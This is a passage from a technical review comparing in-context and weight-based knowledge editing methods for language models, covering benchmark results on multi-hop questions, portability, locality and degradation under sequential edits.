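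Both methods assume that someone has already found the right fact, which is called oracle context. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this highly idealized. A deployed system might hold thousands of edits, and the user won't specify which ones a question depends on.

### MeLLo's loop

MeLLo, which the builders of *MQuAKE* proposed along with their dataset, searches for the edits itself. It turns every edit into a sentence and stores the sentences outside the model. A separate retrieval model, Contriever, represents each sentence as a vector so that the system can find the one closest to a given question. The language model's prompt contains four worked examples of the following loop:

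1. The model writes the next simple sub-question.
2. It drafts an answer from what it learned in training.
3. The retriever finds the stored edit closest to the sub-question and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model states whether the edit contradicts the draft. If it does, the model takes its answer from the edit, and otherwise it keeps the draft.
5. The model writes another sub-question or gives the final answer.

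The table shows how the loop should handle the question "Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies?" It is an illustration, not real model output, though the edit about Glasgow comes from MQuAKE.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | Which university did Watts Humphrey attend? | Which city is the University of Michigan in? |
| Draft answer | Trinity College | Ann Arbor |
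| Closest stored edit | Watts Humphrey attended the University of Michigan | The headquarters of the University of Glasgow is in Beijing |
| Does it contradict the draft? | Yes | No |
| Answer kept | University of Michigan | Ann Arbor |

The second sub-question names the University of Michigan, so the model can look up the city as it would for any name in the text. It no longer has to work out the bridge entity internally, early enough for later layers to use it. The loop also works when the edited fact comes second. For "Which university did the author of *Managing the Software Process* attend?", the first round would produce Humphrey's name, and the second would use it to find the edit.

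The retriever always returns a stored edit, even if none is relevant. The model therefore has to detect when the edit is irrelevant, such as a fact about Glasgow returned for a question about Michigan. It also has to split the question correctly, since a badly worded sub-question can make the retriever return the wrong edit.

### How MeLLo's accuracy changes with more edits

*MQuAKE* tested MeLLo with edits from 1, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 test cases in the store. Each case has up to four edits. For comparison, the table includes GPT-J edited with MEMIT and prompted to write out its reasoning. The last row gives the share of cases in which the retriever found every edit needed for the question when GPT-3.5 wrote the sub-questions.

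| | 1 case | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9% | 20.3% | 15.6% | 14.2% |
| MeLLo, Vicuna-7B | 38.7% | 13.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 30.9% |
| All needed edits found | 88.1% | 68.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% |

These scores are for the version of the dataset that the researchers corrected in September 2024 to remove the conflicts that *DeepEdit* (2024) had reported between edits. Those conflicts would have lowered the score of a method like MeLLo, which searches all the edits at once.

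With only one case's edits in the store, GPT-J with MeLLo did about as well on the new facts as the unedited model had done on the old ones (39.5%). Written reasoning can't explain all of MeLLo's advantage over weight editing, because it raised ROME's score on GPT-J only from 7.4% to 19.9%. But MeLLo's prompt gives the model more help by having it split the question and check each answer.

Most of the decline came between one case and 100. Retrieval became less reliable over the same range, but it wasn't the only source of error. With one case in the store, the retriever found all the edits 88.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 answered 52.1% of the questions. So even when it had every edit it needed, GPT-3.5 can have been right at most 59% of the time. (The paper's text gives 73.1%, which doesn't fit these figures and may be left over from before the correction.)

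The choice of language model also made a large difference. On MQuAKE-T, which uses real changes, GPT-3.5 fell only from 91.1% to 85.5% as the store grew from one case to all 1,868, while GPT-J fell from 85.9% to 30.7%. Both used the same retriever, so the difference must come from the sub-questions they generated or how they handled the retrieved edits. MQuAKE-T is an easier test, with only one edit per case and six kinds of relation.

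### Retrieve, filter, answer

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) is simpler. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) presents it as an alternative to weight editing. A retriever picks the few stored facts most similar to the question. The language model then chooses the best match, or replies that none is relevant. It then answers the question, with the chosen fact in its prompt if there is one.

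The middle step is necessary because similarity is a poor guide to relevance. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, a question about his mother closely resembles the edit because both name him, but its answer should stay the same. He, Song and Sun found that questions of this kind scored about as high on similarity as questions the edits should affect, so no cut-off could separate the two.

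SCR doesn't split the question, which limits how it handles chains. The retriever should find Humphrey's new university for the question about his city, because the question contains his name. But under the filtering prompt, the model is supposed to reject stored facts that can't answer the question, and the fact about his university doesn't mention a city, so a model that followed the prompt literally would discard the edit it needed. The question that identifies Humphrey only by his book, *Managing the Software Process*, is harder still because it shares no name with the edit. SCR also passes on only one fact, so it can't supply both edits when a chain contains two.

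### Why a fact in the prompt supports inference

Once a fact is in the prompt, the model can use it through attention. For a single attention head, leaving out some scaling, the information that token $i$ receives at layer $l$ is

$$a_i^{(l)} = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}^{(l)}\, V^{(l)} h_j^{(l-1)}$$

Here $h_j^{(l-1)}$ is the hidden state at token $j$ after the previous layer, $V^{(l)}$ is a matrix fixed in training, and $w_{ij}^{(l)}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. Because the sum includes every earlier token, information from the new fact can reach each token of a question that follows it, at every layer. ROME instead adds one vector at one layer, scaled by how closely the current key matches the edited key.

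This should help with two-hop questions in particular. The text contains the words "University of Michigan", so the early layers can retrieve facts about the university, including its city, as they would for any other name. Those facts may already be available at the university's name when the model reaches the question. After a weight edit, the text doesn't mention the university, so the model has to produce it internally before it can look up the city.

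It should also matter less whether the edited fact comes first or second. If the model's middle layers determine that Humphrey wrote *Managing the Software Process*, later layers can still attend to the sentence about him in the prompt, whereas an edit to layer 5 would come too early to help.

Finally, the sentence contains both names, and the question's tokens can attend to both, so the model can use the fact in either direction. For example, it can use the sentence to connect a question about the University of Michigan to Humphrey. A ROME edit only makes the university more likely when the text mentions Humphrey.

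Researchers have measured the behaviour this explanation predicts, but they have studied the mechanism much less. On reversed questions, for example, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-J was right 93% of the time with IKE and 46% of the time after a ROME edit. Cohen and colleagues attribute their prompt's success to attention, but they didn't look inside the models, and they suggest that others study how it works.

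The evidence about hidden states is indirect. Shi found that the second lookup works better when the question names the bridge entity, which supports the idea that a name in the text supplies the input that lookup needs. But an in-context edit names the entity in a separate sentence, not in the question.

Shi also used the hidden state that a model has with the new fact in its prompt as a training target, but this worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning. This may be because a model with the fact in its prompt can attend to the word "Latvia", so it doesn't need to build a full representation of Latvia at "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". Copying the hidden state at that description would then leave out most of what makes the prompt useful. One could test this directly by blocking attention to "Latvia" in the prompt at different layers and checking when the model stops answering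 correctly.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Comparisons between editing methods usually change several things at once, including the wording of the fact and the amount of help in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took sets of facts that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't have seen and either fine-tuned the model on them or put them in its prompt. The prompt contained the whole set, except that for the largest sets it contained only an eighth of the documents, because the documents overlapped and longer prompts seemed to confuse the model. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, without showing it the options.

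Lampinen and colleagues began with the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' work on the reversal curse. When the training text always put the name before the description, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name for a description from four options, which is far worse than guessing. When the model had the same text in its prompt instead, it was right nearly every time. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, which the right names never had. The test therefore shows a strong bias towards familiar completions as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

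The advantage was smaller in a second reversal test, which used nonsense words. The model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The unfamiliar words may have made the prompt harder to use. Accuracy with the facts in the prompt fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

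They also tested syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The model had to pick the right conclusion from six options, which combined "all", "some" or "no" with the two possible orders of the terms. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations alone are enough to solve some syllogisms. Putting the two statements in the prompt worked much better.

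The most realistic test used a network of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects. Lampinen and colleagues based it on real categories but used invented words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote the facts into 2,200 short articles. A model that learned that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony. This is close to a two-hop question, with abmes as the bridge entity.

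The prompt again did better overall, but by a moderate margin and with some exceptions:

- Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts. Related facts elsewhere in the articles may have helped. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact makes it easier to guess that eagles are birds.
- When the articles gave only one fact about a category, namely which larger category it belonged to, the model did poorly on its other properties. Putting the articles in the prompt barely helped.
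- The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

The last exception suggests that the advantage depends on how well a model can use a long prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested only these two models, both from the same family and now old, so they couldn't establish how large a model needs to be. Their experiments put whole collections of documents in the prompt, but an edit needs far less text, so a small model might be able to use one sentence about Humphrey even if it struggled with hundreds of articles about gruds.

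An edit is harder in another respect, because the invented facts contradicted nothing the model had already learned, while a model told that Humphrey went to Michigan may still have Trinity College in its weights. The experiment is good evidence that models draw inferences more readily from a prompt than from fine-tuned weights, but it doesn't test whether the prompt will override an old fact.

The difference between fine-tuning on facts and putting them in the prompt also depends on what the training text includes. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training text, fine-tuning often did better than prompting.

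### Stores that the main model never reads

Unlike weight editing, in-context editing keeps the new fact outside the model's weights and gives it to the model as text. SERAC and GRACE also keep the fact outside the weights but don't give it to the model as text, which makes them a useful comparison.

When SERAC's classifier matches a question to a stored edit, a second, smaller model answers it. The main model never receives the edit, so it can't combine the edit with its own knowledge.

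On ZsRE with GPT-J, Yao and colleagues found that SERAC gave the new answer to about 90% of both direct and reworded questions. But it correctly answered only 17.8% of alias questions, 5.5% of two-hop questions and 1.3% of reversed questions. They blame the classifier and the second model's limited ability. The question about Humphrey's city could fail for either reason. If the classifier doesn't match the question to the edit, the main model answers "Dublin". Even with a match, the second model has to supply the location of the University of Michigan.

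GRACE stores hidden states instead of text. It keeps a list, called a codebook, in which each key is the hidden state for an edited question and each value is a replacement state that leads to the new answer. When the model's current hidden state is close enough to a key, GRACE substitutes that key's value. Otherwise it leaves the hidden state unchanged.

He, Song and Sun tested GRACE on three models and two datasets. The edited models gave the new answer to 92–97% of direct questions, but their portability was at most 0.2 percentage points higher than before editing. With SCR, portability on the same tests rose from 5–8% to 26–49%.

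GRACE answered less than 4% of reworded questions correctly, hardly more than the unedited model, because the questions' hidden states were too far from the stored keys. Allowing matches at a much greater distance helped only slightly. If GRACE didn't match the same question in different words, it was unlikely to match a question about a consequence. Even if it did, the stored value would probably make the model answer "University of Michigan" to a question about a city.

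These results show that keeping an edit outside the weights isn't enough to carry it through to its consequences. They are weaker evidence that the main model has to read the edit as text, because both systems often failed to detect that an edit was relevant. IKE did much better than SERAC on the same GPT-J tests, but its prompt always contained the right edit. A fairer comparison would give GPT-J the edit SERAC's classifier selected and let it answer the question itself.

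## How large the measured gap is

In measurements of portability, in-context editing beats weight editing by anywhere from under five percentage points to more than 50, and both extremes come from the same study. The gap depends on the kind of question, the scoring rule and how many edits the model has already received.

### GPT-J in 2023

Yao and colleagues edited one fact at a time in GPT-J, asked questions that depended on it, and undid the edit before making the next one. They built 293 alias questions, 385 reversed questions and 1,037 two-hop questions from ZsRE. IKE, an in-context editing method, used oracle context.

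| Method | Alias | Reversed | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 73.0% | 8.1% | 1.3% |
| MEND | 42.5% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| T-Patcher | 96.7% | 33.6% | 3.1% |
| ROME | 37.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 27.7% | 47.7% | 52.7% |
| IKE | 88.8% | 93.0% | 55.4% |

IKE scored about twice as high as ROME on aliases and reversed questions, but only 4.5 points higher on two-hop questions, which test what most people mean by the consequences of an edit. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, IKE led by 8 points on two-hop questions.

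T-Patcher scored 96.7% on aliases, but an edit that applies too broadly will also pass this test, because the right answer to an alias question is the new object itself. On CounterFact, T-Patcher left only 8.4% of unrelated answers unchanged.

ROME's 46.4% on reversed questions is also odd, because a ROME edit works in only one direction. Some of that score may be partial credit. One sample question that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 asks who Marian Clairmont's sister is, and the answer is Claire Clairmont. A model could get half the name right by copying the surname from the question.

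### Partial credit

Teacher forcing makes partial credit easy to earn, because the model sees the correct answer so far before it predicts each token. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_v\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the correct answer before token $t$.

Yao and colleagues give "Ann Arbor in Michigan State" as the answer about Watts Humphrey's city. A model that would have answered "Dublin" gets the first word wrong. But it will very likely predict "Arbor" after "Ann", and may well predict "Michigan" after "Ann Arbor in", so it could score more than 50%.

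*Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-J and Llama-2-7B on the same two-hop questions. It scored the answers by token overlap, which gives credit for each token shared with the correct answer, and by exact match, which requires the whole answer.

| Method | GPT-J, overlap | GPT-J, exact | Llama-2-7B, overlap | Llama-2-7B, exact |
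|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30.4% | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| ROME | 31.7% | 2.7% | 37.3% | 2.9% |
| MEMIT | 33.0% | 1.4% | 37.0% | 2.5% |
| IKE | 36.5% | 3.6% | 50.9% | 10.9% |

An overlap score of 30% means little, as the fine-tuning row shows. Sun and colleagues limited how far the weights could move, and the fine-tuned GPT-J gave the exact new answer to only 0.1% of direct questions. Yet it scored only 1.3 points below ROME on the two-hop questions. An outdated answer can still score because old and new answers often share words. On ZsRE, 58% of the tokens in Llama-2-7B's outdated answers also appeared in the new correct answer.

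Exact match instead understates success, since a model that answered "Ann Arbor" would get no credit if the expected answer were "Ann Arbor in Michigan State". The true success rates probably lie between the two measurements. On GPT-J, the difference between ROME and IKE is small under either rule. On Llama-2-7B it is much larger, which suggests that the advantage of putting the edited fact in the prompt depends on how well the model can use it.

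Sun and colleagues also measured the share of generated tokens that came from the outdated answer. On GPT-J, it was 16% for ROME, 30% for MEMIT and 12% for IKE. IKE had a different weakness, as 26% of its tokens came from the edit's new object, which is the bridge entity in these questions.

Their remedy, DISCO, compares the model's predictions with and without the edit in its prompt and exaggerates the difference:

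$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{edited}} + \alpha\,(p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}})$$

DISCO was run with $\alpha$ set to 1, and the adjustment was not allowed to raise the probability of any token from the outdated answer or the new object. DISCO also adds a reworded version of the edited question, with its answer, to the prompt. On Llama-2-7B, exact matches rose from 10.9% with IKE to 33.5% with DISCO. Many of IKE's failures therefore happened even though the prompt had already moved the model towards the right answer.

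### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens instead of using teacher forcing, and accepted an answer if any name for the right object appeared in it. They kept an edit only if the model could state the new fact afterwards, and a question only if the model had the knowledge to answer it beforehand. For LLaMA-7B, this left 847 of the 2,000 edits based on recent changes and 44% of their questions. For edits about popular subjects, 87% of the questions remained.

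The filter ensures that a wrong answer isn't due to a failed edit or to the model never having known the second fact. But it kept only the edits that succeeded for each method, so the methods weren't tested on exactly the same questions.

The published averages cover all six RippleEdits criteria, including the two that test whether other facts stay the same. The table adds an average over only logical generalization and the two compositionality criteria, which require the model to infer something from the edit. "Prompt" refers to ICE, the prompt-only baseline of Cohen and colleagues, and the model is LLaMA-7B.

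| Edits | ROME, all six | Prompt, all six | ROME, inference only | Prompt, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent changes | 60.8% | 82.8% | 38.2% | 73.1% |
| Random facts, altered | 48.7% | 82.5% | 46.4% | 75.1% |
| Popular subjects, altered | 49.4% | 81.3% | 25.2% | 70.0% |

On the inference questions alone, the gap is 35 points for recent changes, 29 for random facts and 45 for popular subjects. ROME does worst on popular subjects, whose facts have the most consequences.

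Aliases hardly contribute to the gap here. ROME scored at least 93% on them with LLaMA and at least 90% with GPT-J, the model on which Yao and colleagues measured 37.4%. Much of the difference is probably due to filtering. Cohen and colleagues kept an alias question only if the unedited model could answer it, so the model already recognized the alias. Yao and colleagues had no such check, and GPT-4 invented some of their aliases.

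ROME scored higher than the prompt in one case, GPT-NeoX with recent changes, where it averaged 71.4% against 69.9%. The prompt did better on logical generalization but scored only 29.0% on two-hop questions where the edited fact comes first, compared with 54.3% for ROME. Cohen and colleagues don't explain this. With the same model, the prompt scored at least 90% on such questions in the other two groups of edits, so the low score may be due more to the questions in this group than to prompting.

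The prompt baseline also needs a reasonably capable model. Cohen and colleagues left GPT-2 and GPT-J out of that part of the comparison because at most 20% of the edits were testable.

They then sorted 200 failures for each method. With LLaMA, 20.5% of ROME's failures were the old answer, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and 34.5% were some other wrong answer or unrelated text. With the prompt, 11% were the old answer, 71% were non-answers, and 18% were other wrong answers or unrelated text. Most people would prefer a non-answer to a wrong answer, so the gap in harmful errors is probably larger than the gap in accuracy.

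Non-answers also help explain why GPT-3, which is far larger than LLaMA-7B, didn't do consistently better with the same prompt. On logical generalization, GPT-3 declined to answer in 49 of 100 sampled responses, compared with 28 for LLaMA-7B.

### After a full dataset of edits

A model in use would need many corrections. To test that case, *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He et al.) applied every edit in a dataset one after another, let the final model write up to 50 tokens per answer, and had Qwen2.5-72B judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Its portability questions combine aliases, reversed relations and reasoning. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ZsRE.

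| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |
| ICE (prompt baseline), oracle context | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.9% | 53.8% |
| IKE, oracle context | 95.9% | 97.7% | 4.7% | 52.4% |

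The unedited model scored 3.7% on portability, which is the floor, and 53.8% with the right fact in its prompt, which is a practical ceiling. AlphaEdit closed about 10% of that gap and SCR about 85%. SCR had to find the relevant fact among all the edits, so its score is a fairer comparison for a weight edit than the 53.8%.

On WikiData-counterfact, a dataset drawn from RippleEdits, AlphaEdit did worse on the edits themselves (30.5%) and about the same on portability (8.1%). Portability fell to 32.9% for SCR and 49.2% for the oracle prompt. Across the three general models, the gap between SCR and the oracle prompt was 7 to 11 points on ZsRE and 15 to 17 points on WikiData-counterfact. The two methods use different prompts, so search may not account for the whole gap.

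AlphaEdit scored 8.6% in the benchmark by He and colleagues, but in Shi's tests on Llama-3-8B it answered 46% of two-hop questions when the edited fact came first. When the edited fact came second, it scored only 6% to 12% in Shi's tests. Shi also chose chains in which the models knew most of the second facts, whereas the benchmark by He and colleagues doesn't distinguish a failed inference from a missing fact. AlphaEdit's settings may also matter, since Ren and colleagues found it sensitive to them and to the model's architecture. He and colleagues couldn't complete AlphaEdit's runs on Llama-2 or Mistral, so its score on general models comes from Llama-3.1-8B alone.

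### Whether portability is the hardest property

The four columns don't share a scale, so AlphaEdit's scores are weaker evidence than they seem for the common claim that portability is the hardest of the four properties. The unedited model scores only 14.3% on locality, even though the formula compares a model's answers with those it gave before editing, which should give an unedited model 100%. The benchmark must therefore be using reference answers from the dataset, most of which the model never gave. AlphaEdit's 8.4% on locality is a little under 60% of the unedited model's score, which is a much better result than its 8.6% on portability.

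Portability is AlphaEdit's weakest property by a wide margin when each score is judged against the floor and ceiling of its column. This isn't true of every method, since GRACE already fails on paraphrases, as it did in *Knowledge Updating?*, the earlier paper on SCR by He and colleagues.

IKE is weakest on locality. With Llama-3.1-8B, its locality score was only a third of the unedited model's, while its portability was close to the best in the table. Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness on GPT-J, where IKE scored 59.2% on locality with ZsRE and 35.6% with CounterFact, while ROME scored above 93% on both. However, IKE's prompt states the edited fact before every question, including unrelated ones. When Yao and colleagues put the edited sentence before unrelated questions for every method, ROME scored 50.4% and IKE 66.0%. A system that adds the edit only when it is relevant, such as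 SCR, avoids most of this problem. SCR's locality was slightly above the unedited model's.

RippleEdits allows a better comparison between properties, because the filter removes questions that the model couldn't have answered anyway. After ROME edits to facts about popular subjects in LLaMA, only 20.6% of those subjects' other facts stayed correct. ROME scored about as badly on logical generalization (22.0%) and on two-hop questions where the edited fact came second (16.2%). For edits to random facts, ROME's lowest score was 17.8% on preservation, which tests, for example, whether the model can still name Prince's other siblings after one is added. All of its inference scores were well above that.

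Portability is the hardest property for AlphaEdit in this benchmark, but not for editing methods in general. ROME's edits often miss facts they should change and also alter many unrelated ones.

### Collapse under sequential editing

In the ZsRE table, ROME scores zero on direct questions and unrelated facts as well as on portability. The edited model has stopped working, so its portability score doesn't measure whether edits carry through to their consequences. MEND and several other weight editors scored zero for the same reason.

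Only models that still work after editing show portability failure on its own. He et al. provide two such cases with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. They edited 100 ZsRE facts, first one at a time with a fresh model for each, and then all in sequence. They also tested some of the edited models on five sets of competition-style maths problems.

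| Method | Edit success, single edits | Portability, single edits | Edit success, 100 in sequence | Portability, 100 in sequence | Maths after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 53.5% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 36.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 8.9% | 46.0% | 7.6% | 53.1% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 41.9% | 90.0% | 45.3% | – |
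| ICE (prompt baseline), oracle context | 66.0% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 56.5% | – |

Portability can be low even when editing has not broken the model. After 100 edits, the AlphaEdit model was as good at maths as before and recalled nearly half of the new facts, but its portability was only 3 points above the unedited model's. ROME showed the same pattern in milder form. Its portability after a single edit was less than half of SCR's, although one edit is unlikely to have broken the model, since ten edits lowered its maths score by less than 3 points.

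AlphaEdit degrades less than ROME over long sequences of edits, but each edit carries through to fewer of its consequences. The projection that keeps an edit from affecting other knowledge might cause both results, although the experiment doesn't test this.

Performance collapses after relatively few edits. With ROME, the maths score was 50.7% after 10 edits and zero after 100. With MEND, it was already zero after 10. Yao and colleagues had likewise found that ROME's performance on GPT-J held up for 10 edits but had deteriorated by 100.

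Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The hidden states of a language model vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Take the hidden states for $n$ prompts, and let $u_k$ be one of the principal directions in which they vary and $\sigma_k$ the matching singular value. The typical size of the signal in that direction is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the change relative to that signal is

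$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|u_k^T \Delta h|}{\sigma_k}$$

When the singular value $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small change is large relative to it. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is about 57 million times the smallest. If successive edits push in the same direction, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

Over a sequence of edits, portability fell as the typical $R_k$ rose, with a rank correlation of −0.86 for ROME and −0.81 for MEMIT. For AlphaEdit the correlation was 0.35 and not statistically significant. These results fit the theory, but both quantities also change with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions in each layer that Ren and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B. Since a model can survive a single edit, an $R_k$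 above 1 doesn't mark the point of collapse. Ren and colleagues call the framework a falsifiable hypothesis and not a conclusive theory.

### When written reasoning undoes an edit

After a single edit with ROME, MEND or AlphaEdit, the reasoning model stated the new fact only 36% to 43% of the time. In the examples that He and colleagues print, the model often began with the new answer and then abandoned it.

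In some cases the model's other knowledge overrode the edit. One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model first gave "Dagobert", then rejected that answer and gave Clovis I, on the grounds that Eteocles was a king of the Franks. Dagobert is the name of a Frankish king, so the edit may have led the model to treat Eteocles as a Frank without establishing Dagobert as his father. Another edit made Darius III the spouse of Atreus. The model first described Atreus as a Persian king, which fit the edit, but then identified the name as Greek and concluded that no such marriage was on record.

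The model could also generate a made-up explanation that reconciled the new answer with the old one. After an edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax, the model's output described Hornax as the name of the star and therefore still gave Hercules as the constellation.

In the remaining type of failure, the model's answer drifted away from the question. One edit gave Kanye West a child named William Walker Scranton. The model started to write the name, but then described "William Walker" as a character West had played in a film and ended by giving West's real name.

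He and colleagues don't count each type, and they cut the model off after 1,024 tokens, so some answers may simply have been incomplete. But the examples complicate the case for letting a model write out its steps, which worked well when Ye and colleagues tested a ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B. Writing down "University of Michigan" helps the model find the city, but writing more can also bring up Trinity College and lead the model to switch its answer. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on how thoroughly the edit has replaced the old fact.

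The reasoning model didn't always give the new answer, even with the new fact in the prompt. It did so 66% of the time with the ICE prompt, which has the instruction to imagine that the fact is true, and 85% of the time with SCR's prompt, which has the instruction to answer from an "updated fact".

### Events instead of triples

News events usually change several facts at once. The ELKEN dataset pairs such events with questions about their consequences. He et al. used it to compare the methods again, leaving out questions about future trends because other factors could affect the answers.

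| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Portability, single edits | Portability, in sequence | Locality, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.1% | 7.1% | 56.7% |
| ROME | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.6% | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SCR | 43.6% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| ICE (prompt baseline), oracle context | 46.2% | 46.2% | 66.3% |

He and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit deteriorates badly on events. This is true of its locality, but its portability is higher on events than on either set of triples and about twice that of the unedited model. It still trails SCR by 39 points after sequential editing, about the same gap as on ZsRE.

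The comparison puts weight editors at a disadvantage. They need triples, so GPT-4o broke each event into separate facts, which can lose information, while SCR and the prompt baseline received the original text. In one worked example from GPT-4o's instructions, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints its chief executive. The resulting triples record the company and the chief executive but leave out Bergen, so a weight editor given only those triples can't answer questions about the location. But anyone using a weight editor on real news would face the same conversion.

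### Larger models

None of these studies edited the weights of a model with more than 20 billion parameters, and most used models with 6 to 8 billion. In 2026, Ren and colleagues extended the benchmark to Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B and found that SCR beat every weight editor in all the conditions they tested.

Weight editing and in-context editing both seem to work better in larger models. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's average score on RippleEdits rose substantially from the smallest GPT-2 model they tested to GPT-NeoX. Sun and colleagues found that IKE's exact-match rate on two-hop questions rose from 10.9% with Llama-2-7B to 18.1% with Llama-2-13B. Neither result shows whether the gap would narrow or widen in a model many times larger.

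### The cost in time

In-context editing is quicker to set up than weight editing but slower to use. Yao and colleagues timed ten ZsRE edits to GPT-J on two V100 graphics cards. ROME took 183 seconds, MEMIT took 146, and T-Patcher took about half an hour. MEND took half a second, but only after more than seven hours of training. ROME and MEMIT also need statistics about the model's keys, which can take hours or days to compute, but only once per model. On a newer card with Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues measured 154 seconds for ten ROME edits and 32 for IKE.

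With SCR, adding an edit only requires storing another sentence, but every later answer takes longer than it would after a weight edit. A weight edit is slower to make, but it could eventually save time overall if users constantly ask for the fact itself and not for something that follows from it.

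## Where in-context editing fails

An in-context editing system has to find the right edit, get the model to follow it and leave other answers unchanged. All of this is harder when a question depends on several edits.

### Edits that the question doesn't mention

*Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares several systems on a question from MQuAKE about iOS 9, a phone operating system. The question asks for the capital of the country where the CEO of iOS 9's developer is a citizen. Answering it takes four facts, three of them edited.

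| Step | Fact needed | Edited from | Does the question name the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NeXT developed iOS 9 | Apple | Yes |
| 2 | Steve Jobs is the CEO of NeXT | Not edited | No |
| 3 | Steve Jobs is a citizen of South Korea | United States | No |
| 4 | The capital of South Korea is Chiavari | Seoul | No |

A search using the whole question should find the first edit, because both mention iOS 9. The other two edits are about Steve Jobs and South Korea. They share only general words with the question, such as "citizenship" and "capital", which also appear in many other edits in the store. The system has to work through the chain to find out what to search for. If it misses the first edit, it will probably look up Apple's current CEO and never search for Steve Jobs.

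When retrieval fails, existing systems often fall back on what the model learned in training (*Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, 2025). Users may not notice the failure, because the model still gives a fluent answer based on the old fact.

Splitting the question into steps, as MeLLo does, helps only if the steps match the stored edits. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about where the First Lady of the United States was born. Suppose the store contains an edit that changes who the president is. If the model's first sub-question is "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" rather than the necessary question of who the president is, the search may not find that edit, and the model may name the previous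 president's wife.

The IRAKE system searches the store of edits before it splits the question. The language model picks the edit that looks most useful, and IRAKE uses the question that edit answers ("Who is the president of the United States?") as a hint for the next step. It holds back the new answer here because a fact that contradicts the model's knowledge could disrupt the reasoning. It also shows the model a worked solution to a similar question. If a hint leads to a chain that finds no further edits, IRAKE goes back and tries without it.

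The table gives accuracy with Llama-3-8B on a version of MQuAKE without conflicting edits. PokeMQA also splits questions into steps, but uses a separate classifier to judge whether an edit applies.

| Method | Edits from 1 case stored | 100 cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 36.6% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| PokeMQA | 48.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| IRAKE | 65.3% | 58.5% | 55.2% |

As the store of edits grew, MeLLo lost about 60% of its accuracy and IRAKE about 15%. But IRAKE's worked solutions come from the dataset's own training set, so it may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of question. With all edits stored, about a fifth of IRAKE's correct answers had steps that didn't match the right chain.

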